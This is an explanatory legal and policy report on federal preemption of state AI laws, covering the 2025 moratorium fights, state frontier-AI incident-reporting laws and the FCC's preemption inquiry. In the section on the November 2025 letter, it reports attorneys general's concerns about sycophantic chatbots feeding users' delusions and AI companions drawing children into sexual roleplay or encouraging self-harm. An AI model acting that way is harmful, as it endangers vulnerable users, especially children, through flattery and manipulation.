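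State laws could still be challenged as unconstitutional under the clause. A company could argue that a state AI law places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce, which is one of the arguments the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force was set up to make. Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise be unconstitutional on that ground, but courts expect it to do so unmistakably. A clause stating only that the federal Act does not preempt state law probably wouldn't be enough.

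A non-preemption clause would give a state no defence against a First Amendment challenge, because Congress can't permit states to violate the right to free speech. A developer might argue, for instance, that a state law requiring it to publish its safety plans forces it to speak.

### How concurrent enforcement works

Under concurrent enforcement, state attorneys general can enforce a federal law alongside federal agencies. Andrews (2024), in *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes*, lists about 30 provisions involving attorneys general in the commerce title of the U.S. Code alone, on subjects from ticket sales to tobacco, although not all of them authorise lawsuits. The terms vary a good deal:

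| | Dodd-Frank | CAN-SPAM | COPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue for the state | The attorney general; state regulators, against companies that the state charters or licenses | The attorney general or another state official or agency | The attorney general |
| Which court | Federal or state court in that state | Federal court | Federal court |
| Remedies | Those in the federal statute and in other law | An injunction, or the larger of residents' actual losses and up to $250 per message, with a $2 million cap for most violations | An injunction, an order to comply, damages, restitution or other relief |
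| Notice to the federal agency | Written notice and the full complaint before suing, or immediately afterwards if that is not practicable | The same | Written notice and the complaint before suing, or at the same time if that is not feasible |
| What the agency may do | Join the case, move it to federal court and appeal | The same | Join the case and appeal |

CAN-SPAM has the biggest restriction. Once the FTC or another federal agency has started a case against a defendant, no state may sue that defendant under the Act over the same violations until the federal case ends. If Congress put this rule in an AI law, every state could be kept waiting while a federal agency pursued a case slowly or timidly. Dodd-Frank's section on state suits has no such rule, so it comes closer to the "full authority" that the attorneys general requested.

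Under Dodd-Frank, however, a state attorney general can enforce the Bureau's regulations against a national bank but not the statute itself. If an AI law had a similar exception for the largest developers, states could not act under it against those companies until a federal agency wrote regulations.

CAN-SPAM and COPPA let a state sue when its attorney general has reason to believe that a violation has harmed or threatened its residents' interests. A spam email affects the person who receives it, but in an AI safety case, it is less obvious which states' residents suffer when a developer in California fails to report an incident. A late report may also cause no measurable financial loss. Unless Congress set a fixed penalty, as CAN-SPAM does with its payment per message, the state might win little more than an order to file the report.

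The two requests in the September letter suit different members of the coalition. Concurrent enforcement matters most to states with no AI law of their own, because it would give their attorneys general new federal rules to enforce without a vote in the state legislature. In those states, a non-preemption clause would preserve general laws on things like fraud and consumer protection. The clause is probably more valuable to California, New York and Illinois, which have more to lose from preemption.

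### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Illinois used the same basic template as the other two states, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

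Illinois goes further in some respects. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The software distributor Carahsoft says the first audits will take place in 2028 and the maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It adds that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating AI, even though it opposes Congress placing a similar bar on states.

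The laws differ most in their deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate law-enforcement or public-safety authority. Ordinary reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

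When the 72-hour period starts could matter as much as its length. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had warning signs long before its monitoring raised an alert. If a similar event met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the state and the company could disagree by weeks about when the period began.

### Worked example: a hypothetical federal deadline of seven days

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal office within seven days. A developer learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three state laws should be in force, and nobody is in immediate physical danger. If every reporting period starts then, New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, the federal deadline is Monday 8 March, and California's is Tuesday 16 March.

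The developer's duties would depend on how Congress treated state law:

| | New York | California | A state with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | State report by 4 March, federal report by 8 March | Federal report by 8 March, state report by 16 March | Federal report by 8 March |
| Federal ceiling | Federal report by 8 March; the 72-hour rule falls | Federal report by 8 March; the state report may fall too | Federal report by 8 March |
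| Moratorium without federal rules | No report under an AI law | No report under an AI law | No report under an AI law |
| Non-preemption clause with concurrent enforcement | State report by 4 March, federal report by 8 March; the state can enforce both | Federal report by 8 March, state report by 16 March; the state can enforce both | Federal report by 8 March; the state can enforce it |

Illinois would have the same deadlines as New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how the state's law avoids duplicate work. Illinois must list federal rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer can then satisfy the state by following those. Illinois would have little reason to list a seven-day federal deadline, which is looser than its own 72-hour one, but a 48-hour federal deadline would be a much better candidate.

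Under a federal floor, California's longer deadline gives the developer no extra time for the federal report. A company operating in all these states would probably prepare one account of the incident by 4 March and send it to everyone. The strictest state's deadline would then in effect apply nationwide, which some people would see as an advantage of state laws and others as a reason to preempt them.

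The effect of a ceiling depends on its wording. If Congress barred state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, New York could probably still enforce an identical seven-day duty and attach its own remedies, judging by the Supreme Court cases that Adkins and colleagues discuss. But a court might treat a separate report to a state office as an additional requirement, even if it was due on the same day. Illinois's 24-hour rule for life-threatening incidents could also be preempted. Unless Congress made an exception, a developer could then wait up to seven days before telling anyone about an immediate danger.

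Under a moratorium without federal rules, the seven-day duty would not exist and the state deadlines would be unenforceable. The developer could choose whether to report the incident, unless a more general law still required a report.

Under a non-preemption clause with concurrent enforcement, the developer would face the same deadlines as under a floor, but more officials could act if it missed them. Suppose it had filed nothing by 9 March. New York could sue under both its own law and the federal one. California could sue over the missing federal report, a week before its own deadline expired. An attorney general in a state with no AI law could also sue, after sending the complaint to the federal agency. If that agency had sued first and Congress had copied the CAN-SPAM restriction, the states would have to hold back their federal claims, but New York could still enforce its own 72-hour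 rule.

The developer might argue that the federal rule preempts New York's because the two conflict. Since the developer could obey both by reporting early, it would have to show that the shorter deadline obstructed a federal purpose. That argument would be fairly strong if the federal office had chosen seven days to keep news of an unrepaired security flaw among as few people as possible, but weak if the office had merely thought a shorter deadline would cost too much. The Court rejected a similar argument about seatbelts in *Williamson*. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by stating in the Act that a shorter state deadline does not conflict with the federal one.

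## Why did attorneys general oppose a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025?

State attorneys general asked for federal AI rules two years before they opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. In June 2023, a bipartisan coalition of them responded to a request for public comment on how to make AI systems accountable. The request came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department office that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. The coalition proposed a federal framework for high-risk AI that state attorneys general could enforce alongside federal authorities.

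A framework of this kind sets the strictest rules for the systems that can do the most harm. Software that helps a bank decide who gets a mortgage would face stricter rules than software that recommends songs. The practical argument for state enforcement is that state authorities often receive consumers' complaints first, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

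The 2023 comment helps explain the 2025 objection. The attorneys general did not oppose Congress regulating AI, but they objected to losing their own laws without getting federal ones in return.

### The letter of 16 May 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its ten-year moratorium on 13 May 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, said it would broadly preempt state AI laws by banning their enforcement. On 16 May, 40 attorneys general sent congressional leaders a letter through NAAG asking them to reject the moratorium.

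The committee had put the moratorium in a budget bill that Republicans were moving through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority but is supposed to exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. The bill's layout suggests how the drafters hoped to get around this restriction. According to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, the moratorium came right after a list of things the Commerce Department could buy with new money, such as commercial AI to replace its old business systems. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who supported the moratorium, told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure it could get through Senate procedure.

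The committee's text would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems include software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as whether a landlord accepts a tenant. Because the text barred enforcement, it would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

The attorneys general expected the moratorium to affect hundreds of existing and pending laws. Their examples included laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, and spam calls and texts. Other state laws required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with certain kinds of AI, or protected people from fake endorsements in their name. Most of these laws address a specific harm and few regulate how developers build models, so the moratorium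 would have covered much more than rules for companies like OpenAI or Google.

The attorneys general mainly objected that the bill offered no federal scheme to replace the state laws. In a passage that StateScoop quotes, they described this as "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". They called it "irresponsible" to stop all state action while Congress failed to act.

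"Entirely unprotected" is an exaggeration. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, read the clause as sparing neutral laws that treat AI and other technology alike. If that reading is right, a state could still have sued a chatbot company for deceiving its customers. Congress had also just passed a bill with stricter penalties for distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Fortune expected the president to sign it within days. But a neutral law against deception does not require a company to disclose that a caller is a machine, or stop landlords from using the same rent-setting software. The attorneys general were right that the moratorium would leave a gap in protections like those.

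The attorneys general also said that if Congress was serious about AI, they were ready to work with it along the lines of the 2023 comment. They conceded that AI raises national security issues that are the federal government's responsibility, and agreed that the United States should lead the world in the technology.

The concession did little harm to their argument in May 2025, when the state laws they were defending dealt with issues such as rents, robocalls and fake endorsements. It became more awkward later that year, when California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is both a danger to Californians and a national security problem, and the attorneys general did not say who should regulate it.

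### How the Senate came to remove the moratorium

IAPP reported that the House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Members were voting on the whole bill, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the moratorium. By then, the House had changed the clause to cover state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and to exempt laws that impose criminal penalties.

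The exemption addressed part of the letter's objections. Many states have criminal laws against sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors could have kept enforcing them. But the exemption did not cover rules that states enforce through civil penalties, which is how attorneys general usually deal with companies.

The Senate text of 5 June kept the ten-year moratorium but made it a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then introduced an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt*. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

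Hung (2026) calls the Senate's 99–1 vote "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose a moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) argues instead that the proposal failed because of how its supporters had shaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because almost every senator opposed a ban. The second reading fits the facts better, since Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted with the majority and later promised to bring the idea back. Supporters have little reason to go on record for a measure that is clearly going to lose, so a lopsided vote can understate its support.

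It is also unclear how much the letter mattered. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) says a bipartisan group of attorneys general "successfully defeated" the proposal. But the House passed the bill six days after receiving their letter, and StateScoop reported that more than 140 civil-society groups also opposed the moratorium. The attorneys general probably helped by making it politically safer for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium, since officials of their own party had signed the letter.

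### The letter of 25 November 2025

In November, House Republicans were considering another attempt to pass the ban, this time as part of the annual defence authorization bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so a provision attached to it is more likely to pass than one that must pass alone. On 18 November, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and complained that overregulation by the states was threatening growth. He said lawmakers could put the standard in the defence bill or in a separate one.

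A week later, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the effort (NAAG, 2025), and two of those four states had Republican attorneys general. Cohen Seglias counted 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents among the signatories. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, although Insurance Journal (2025) reported 35 states and Connecticut's attorney general spoke of a coalition of 37.

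The attorneys general opposed the ban before they had seen its text. Inside Investigator noted the day after the letter that the ban's exact language was unclear. The attorneys general could not know whether it would exempt criminal laws, as the House had done in May, or come with federal rules. They therefore opposed "broad" preemption and a blanket moratorium, which left room for a narrower bill that some of them might have accepted.

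The biggest change from May was the attention to chatbots. In a passage reproduced in Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban on State AI Protections*, the attorneys general said they were "deeply troubled by sycophantic and delusional generative AI outputs". A sycophantic chatbot agrees too readily with its user, which is dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. The attorneys general linked these outputs to mental illness, suicide, self-harm and violence. They also worried about AI "companions" that engaged children in sexual roleplay, encouraged them to attempt suicide or develop eating disorders, and urged them to spend time with the AI instead of family and friends.

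These examples strengthened their argument about speed. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes chatbots' conversations with children as one of the attorneys general's more recent concerns. If a harm can become a priority within six months, a ten-year ban is hard to justify, because nobody can predict which laws states will need. Only one of the fifty state legislatures has to act for its residents to get protection and for other states to see whether the law works, so the argument holds even if state legislators are no wiser than members of Congress.

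The attorneys general called states "laboratories of democracy." They wanted narrow new laws, such as those on deepfakes, to complement the older statutes against unfair and deceptive practices. The lawsuits that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026 give some support to the view that the older statutes were enough, but a legislature can act before a victim sues. For example, it can require chatbots to respond in a certain way to a suicidal child.

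The attorneys general listed many of the same state laws as in May and added that twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, most of these privacy laws let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks of making them. A ban on regulating "automated decision systems" could have disabled those provisions, even though few people would call a privacy statute an AI law.

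The attorneys general also argued that a moratorium would harm American leadership rather than protect it. *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (MLex, 2025) quotes them as writing that a moratorium "would put us behind by tying states' hands". This is one of the weaker parts of the letter. Restricting state regulation might well leave the public less safe, but it is not obvious why it would slow American developers, and the quoted lines contain no evidence that it would.

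As in May, the attorneys general ended by offering to work with Congress "on a substantive effort" if it was serious about AI. They asked for federal and state governments to develop rules together, but did not say whether states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Leaving that open probably made the letter easier to sign. Colorado's Phil Weiser, who wrote separately, was prepared to accept preemption in return for a strong federal framework.

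In their own statements, the signatories gave quite different reasons. Idaho's Raúl Labrador, a Republican, objected in principle to Washington "telling a state what it can and cannot do" to keep its citizens safe, as long as the state stays within the Constitution. He pointed to Idaho's ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which had already led to a felony conviction. That law is not the best example of what a moratorium would block, because the House's May version exempted criminal penalties and so would presumably have left it in force.

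Connecticut's William Tong, a Democrat, called the proposal "a handout to Big Tech", and New Jersey's Matthew Platkin said it would enrich a few AI companies and executives at residents' expense. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina came closest to the letter's reasoning when he said, "Congress can't fail to create real safeguards and then block the states". Labrador's objection would apply even to a ban paired with excellent federal rules, but Jackson's would be much weaker in that case. The coalition could hold together in 2025 because both men had reason to oppose the moratorium.

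### Bonta's separate letter

California's Rob Bonta signed the joint letter, but his own earlier letter, written on 21 November, was more specific about what he wanted from Congress. "Any federal AI law should serve as a floor, not a ceiling," the California Attorney General (2025) wrote, so that states could go further where they needed to.

California had more at stake than most states. Bonta cited the state's new reporting and transparency requirements for frontier models, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and its efforts to protect children from dangerous chatbots. He also mentioned his office's guidance that AI companies, like any other business, must obey existing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws.

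He answered the claim that state rules hold back innovation by pointing to California, which he wrote had the first comprehensive state privacy law in the country and 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies. This shows that a state can regulate technology companies without driving them all away. But companies have other reasons to be in California, including its universities, investors and engineers, and most of the AI rules were too new to have had much effect, so the example does not show that regulation is harmless. It also leaves out the cost to a company in Ohio of following California's rules along with those of other states.

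Bonta asked Congress to limit the defence bill to defence matters, and the attorneys general jointly made the same procedural objection. The objection is reasonable because lawmakers who oppose a moratorium may still vote for it if it is attached to a bill that pays soldiers, which makes it hard to tell whether a majority wants the moratorium.

### Why the second attempt failed

Congress left the preemption language out of the final defence law in December, according to Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. JURIST reported that more than 270 state lawmakers had also objected. On 26 November, a group of House members wrote to congressional leaders to oppose reviving the moratorium in the defence bill.

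Unlike in July, senators did not vote separately on the question, so their reasons are even harder to judge. Leaders may have dropped the language because they lacked the votes, or because they did not want a dispute over AI to delay the defence bill. Either way, they had not rejected preemption in principle, and the president turned to an executive order that same month.

### The case for a pause

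Supporters of a moratorium responded to the complaint that nothing would replace state laws by arguing that a pause would give Congress time to write a replacement. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, made this argument in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*. The group called for a "narrowly tailored" pause on new and pending state laws while Congress worked on a national framework, and denied that this would prevent states from protecting consumers.

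The argument for a short pause has some merit, because a federal framework gets harder to agree on as state laws accumulate. Once a state law takes effect, companies spend money complying with it, officials build careers on enforcing it, and the state's members of Congress will want to defend it. A pause before most of these laws took effect could have made the negotiations simpler, and some important ones were due to take effect in 2026.

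Supporters also argued that AI is naturally a federal subject. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Moreno told Fortune. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says AI is almost always a matter of interstate commerce, and warns that state rules could derail the light-touch approach it credits for American leadership during the internet era. However, Cato does not automatically support every preemption bill, and says the details of any moratorium will matter.

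The number of state bills gave the argument some urgency. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, which called this "regulatory chaos". But most bills do not become law. Cato counted more than 160 state AI laws that passed, including studies of the technology's likely effects, which cost AI companies very little. The 1,000 bills are better evidence of how worried legislators were about AI than of how many rules companies had to follow.

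The James Madison Institute also found it ironic that state officials could organise a national campaign against preemption but not agree on common rules. That was a fair criticism in 2025, but states have done better since, with Illinois borrowing much of its frontier AI law from California and New York. The institute's claim that states were competing to impose the most "draconian" rules on the whole country is harder to accept, because the laws that Idaho and North Carolina were defending dealt with sexual abuse images, revenge porn and sextortion.

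The moratorium Congress considered fit this defence poorly. The American Innovators Network was defending a pause on new and pending state laws, but the House version would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws. It would have lasted ten years, although ChatGPT had been available for less than three, and it did not require Congress to produce anything before it expired.

A ten-year ban on state AI laws could have made federal rules less likely, because companies that dislike state laws would have lost much of their reason to support a federal law replacing them. The Center for American Progress suspects that the largest companies want looser rules as well as clearer ones. A pause of a year or two, limited to laws that had not yet taken effect, would have answered most of these objections. The attorneys general would have had a harder time calling such a pause irresponsible, though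 it would still have left people without some protections while it lasted.

### Is a bare ban on state enforcement constitutional?

The attorneys general argued mainly that a moratorium was bad policy. Several lawyers went further, arguing that Congress had no power to impose one without setting federal rules of its own. They relied on the anti-commandeering doctrine, which prevents Congress from ordering state governments to carry out federal policy. The Supreme Court bases the doctrine on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

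The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorising sports betting, and sports leagues sued New Jersey when it tried to allow it. The leagues argued that the law only forbade New Jersey to do something and did not order it to do anything. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction and struck the law down. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that negative commands intrude on a state's sovereignty as much as positive ones, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains. Congress could ban sports betting itself, but it could not make New Jersey's legislature keep a ban.

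The moratorium looked similar because it restricted states and set no rules for anyone else. An essay in Just Security paraphrases Congress's position as "we choose not to regulate, and we won't let states either", and calls this an unusual and probably unconstitutional use of national power.

Supporters of the moratorium pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the tax ban was narrow and short-term, and that even it might not survive a challenge under *Murphy*. If so, a ban on almost all state AI rules would be more vulnerable to such a challenge.

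A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation disagrees. He thinks that broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea but within Congress's power, and that neither full preemption nor a temporary moratorium would violate the doctrine.

He is probably right about most of what the moratorium covered, because a court could have read it as giving companies a federal right to operate without state AI regulation for ten years. A developer facing a penalty under a state AI law could have claimed that right in court, as airlines can when a state tries to regulate their fares. The sports-betting law gave private people no new freedom, because it kept state restrictions in place by preventing New Jersey from lifting them.

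The moratorium would still have been unusual because it came without federal rules. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "completely unprecedented" because it would have displaced a very broad category of state law and replaced it with nothing. The institute found that similarly broad preemption measures, such as the one for medical devices, came with extensive federal regulation. The airline statute is a partial exception, though it is much narrower. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated a lack of precedent as a warning sign, so the states could have used this point in court, but it would have been unlikely to win the case on its own.

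The states would have had a better argument about laws that govern their own use of AI. Suppose a state forbids its welfare office from cutting off benefits based only on an automated decision. That law restricts state employees, not a private company. If Congress stopped the state from enforcing it, Congress would be interfering in how a state runs its own offices, and it is hard to see whose private right it would be protecting. A court could have struck down the moratorium for such laws and upheld it for the rest.

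It matters less that the moratorium barred states from enforcing AI laws rather than from enacting them. States could still have passed AI laws, perhaps to take effect when the ten years ran out, so Congress could say it was not controlling how state legislators voted. But New Jersey would have had much the same complaint in *Murphy* if Congress had let it pass a betting law and then forbidden it to issue any licences. The stronger defence is still that the moratorium would have given companies a right.

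Congress could have removed much of the doubt through careful drafting. It could have written that any person may develop and sell an AI system free of state regulation for ten years. That would have nearly the same effect as the House's text but would plainly give private parties a right. Congress could also have exempted states' rules for their own agencies.

The Senate's version raised a different question because it offered the states money instead of giving them an order. Congress may attach conditions to federal funds, but the Supreme Court held in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) that states must have a real choice about whether to accept them. That case concerned a threat to withdraw all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which makes up a large part of every state's budget. Broadband grants are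 far smaller, so a state would have struggled to show that it could not afford to refuse them. The Court also expects a condition to be related to the purpose of the money, so a state might have had more success arguing that AI laws have too little to do with broadband.

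## On what grounds did states tell the FCC it cannot override state AI laws?

While Congress argued over a ban on state AI laws in 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether it could override some of those laws itself. The FCC regulates telephone, radio and cable companies, and it can strike down state and local rules that stop companies from providing telecommunications service. In filings of 17 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, groups of states told the FCC that this power does not cover state AI laws. They are mostly right. Their strongest argument is that the statute deals with barriers to telecommunications, and nobody had shown that a state AI law was one.

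### What the FCC asked in September 2025

The idea came from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act of 1934. The advocacy group Public Knowledge called this almost a non-sequitur in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, because it found nothing relevant in the Act. In the group's view, the White House chose the FCC because no other federal agency had both the power to preempt state laws and even a vague connection to AI.

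On 16 September, FCC chair Brendan Carr floated preempting state AI rules like those of California and New York, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025). Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that he described the laws he was targeting as "heavy handed", but that experts doubted he had the authority to preempt them.

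Two weeks later, the FCC opened two proceedings on how to speed up the building of communications networks. One was a notice of inquiry about wireline networks, such as fibre-optic cable. Agencies use these notices to gather information before proposing anything. In one sentence of paragraph 53, the FCC asked whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications service.

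The other was a notice of proposed rulemaking about wireless networks, which can lead directly to binding rules. Paragraphs 75 to 78 discuss AI (Federal Register, 2025). The FCC observed that mobile operators use AI to manage their networks and face a complex set of state and local AI rules. It asked commenters to give examples of rules that get in the way and to "provide legal theories" on how it could preempt them.

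In paragraph 56, the FCC maintained that it can issue declaratory rulings, which are official interpretations of the law, on its own initiative. It also said that nothing in the relevant section stops it from declaring a whole category of state laws invalid. If that is right, the FCC could go from a vague question to a broad ruling without proposing a rule, which would help explain why 23 attorneys general responded to a sentence in an inquiry.

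Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, objected from the start. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) supported building broadband faster. But she called the FCC's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best", according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, and warned the agency against trying "to fulfill a failed congressional effort".

### What Executive Order 14365 added

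President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. Commerce was to look especially for laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or force disclosures that violate the First Amendment, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

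The order would also make states with onerous laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the part of their federal broadband grants not spent on building connections. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on AI* (2025) notes that this condition applies only to the "maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This limit matters because Congress created the grants and a president cannot freely add conditions to them. Colorado's Phil Weiser threatened to sue over the order, in what would have been his 51st lawsuit against the administration.

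Trump also told the FCC to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what developers must report and disclose about their AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Roy (2025) reported the next day in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that Carr had agreed to do so. On 17 December, the date of the states' first filing, a senator asked Carr whether Congress or the agencies had the authority to preempt. According to FedScoop, Carr answered that the FCC would start the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

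This standard would need much more legal authority than anything in the September notices. The FCC can rely on a power Congress gave it in 1996 to remove an obstacle to telephone service, but it would need a statute that lets it regulate AI developers to write disclosure rules for OpenAI or Google. Although the states were answering the September notices, some of their arguments are stronger against the president's plan.

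### Who signed the two filings

Weiser led the first filing, the state attorneys general's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), for 22 states and the District of Columbia. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) counts 21 Democratic signatories and two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Derek Brown of Utah.

Nineteen states made nearly the same argument about wireless networks in their attorneys general's *Reply Comments of the States* (2026). Michigan joined this filing, while Arizona, the District of Columbia, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Utah did not. Regulatory Oversight cautions that their reasons for not signing may have been unrelated to the content.

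Eleven Republicans had signed the November letter to Congress, so the coalition at the FCC was much less bipartisan. This may be partly because a Republican attorney general could oppose a ban in Congress without accusing the president's FCC chair of exceeding his powers.

The states were replying to comments from supporters of preemption, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade association of competitive telecommunications and technology companies. In the wireless proceeding, the states also replied to CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, and the conservative CPAC Foundation.

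### AI as a kind of software

The states first point out that the FCC never defined AI. In their view, AI is a decades-old form of software now used for everything from predicting demand for cereal to steering cars. They argue that if the FCC had power over how states oversee software's decisions, it would have to be ready to "regulate the entire economy", including driverless cars and the work of lawyers.

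The states point out that none of the supporters had defined AI either. The CPAC Foundation wanted targeted preemption of rules on the "advanced software, automated systems, and data-driven tools" that communications companies use, a phrase that covers almost any computer program. INCOMPAS (2025) was more careful, saying that its proposal "does not regulate AI models writ large" and would apply only to state measures that impede running networks, such as limits on using AI to manage traffic or predict equipment failures.

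The missing definition of AI is a good reason not to issue a ruling yet, but it does not show that the FCC lacks the power to override state AI laws. The FCC could define AI narrowly, as software that carriers use to run their networks, and limit its ruling to that software.

The states also slightly overstate their case when they write that the FCC has never sought to regulate software. In February 2024, the agency ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as artificial voices under a federal law on telephone calls. But that ruling applies to AI only when someone uses it to make a call, so it gives the FCC no authority over other uses of AI.

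### Is AI an information service?

The Communications Act distinguishes telecommunications from information services. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a way to generate, store, transform or process information through telecommunications. For example, a phone call is telecommunications, while a search engine used over the same line is an information service.

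A chatbot takes in a question and sends back text that the user did not write, so it is clearly an information service. The states quote a 2025 federal appeals court opinion saying "everyone agrees" that online services such as Netflix and Google are information services. This argument is very hard to rebut for chatbots, image generators and rent-setting software.

INCOMPAS focused instead on AI inside the network. Its members are developing tools to spot robocalls, prioritize emergency calls and turn text into speech for people with disabilities. State restrictions on those tools could worsen a carrier's telephone service, however the law classifies the tools.

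The Act's wording supports INCOMPAS on this point. Its definition of an information service excludes capabilities used to manage, control or operate a telecommunications system, an exclusion the states do not quote. A carrier's traffic-management AI is therefore probably not an information service. The states' argument protects a state law on companion chatbots much better than it would protect one on how phone companies may route calls.

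### Can an agency preempt what it cannot regulate?

The states next argue that the FCC cannot preempt state law in a field it has no power to regulate. They rely on *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), which concerned the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules. Those rules had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In repealing them, the FCC classified broadband as an information service, which gave up most of its power to regulate broadband, and also forbade states to adopt rules of their own. The appeals court let most of the repeal stand but struck down the ban on state rules, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

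Public Knowledge argues that the FCC's case is especially weak while broadband remains in that category. If the FCC has little power over a household's internet connection, it seems unlikely to have more over a chatbot the household uses through that connection.

INCOMPAS responds by citing the FCC's "ancillary" authority, which lets the agency act beyond its express powers when necessary to carry out a duty that Congress gave it. The Supreme Court has upheld FCC preemption of state and local cable television rules on this basis. But INCOMPAS concedes that the FCC must tie any such action to a specific statutory duty. Two of the duties it lists, keeping phone rates reasonable and supporting service in places that are expensive to reach, have little to do with a state law on deepfakes.

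*Mozilla* is less helpful to the states when the FCC uses an express power to remove barriers. For example, Congress has empowered the FCC to preempt a city's street-digging fee if it keeps a phone company from laying cable, even though the FCC does not regulate street repair. The FCC could likewise preempt a state AI law that actually blocked telephone service. But *Mozilla* is probably the states' best case against the disclosure standard in the executive order, because the FCC would be regulating AI developers directly.

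### What sections 253 and 332(c)(7) cover

The express power in question is Section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Both sides accept that a requirement short of a total ban can be unlawful if it materially inhibits a company from providing service, but they disagree about what evidence the FCC needs.

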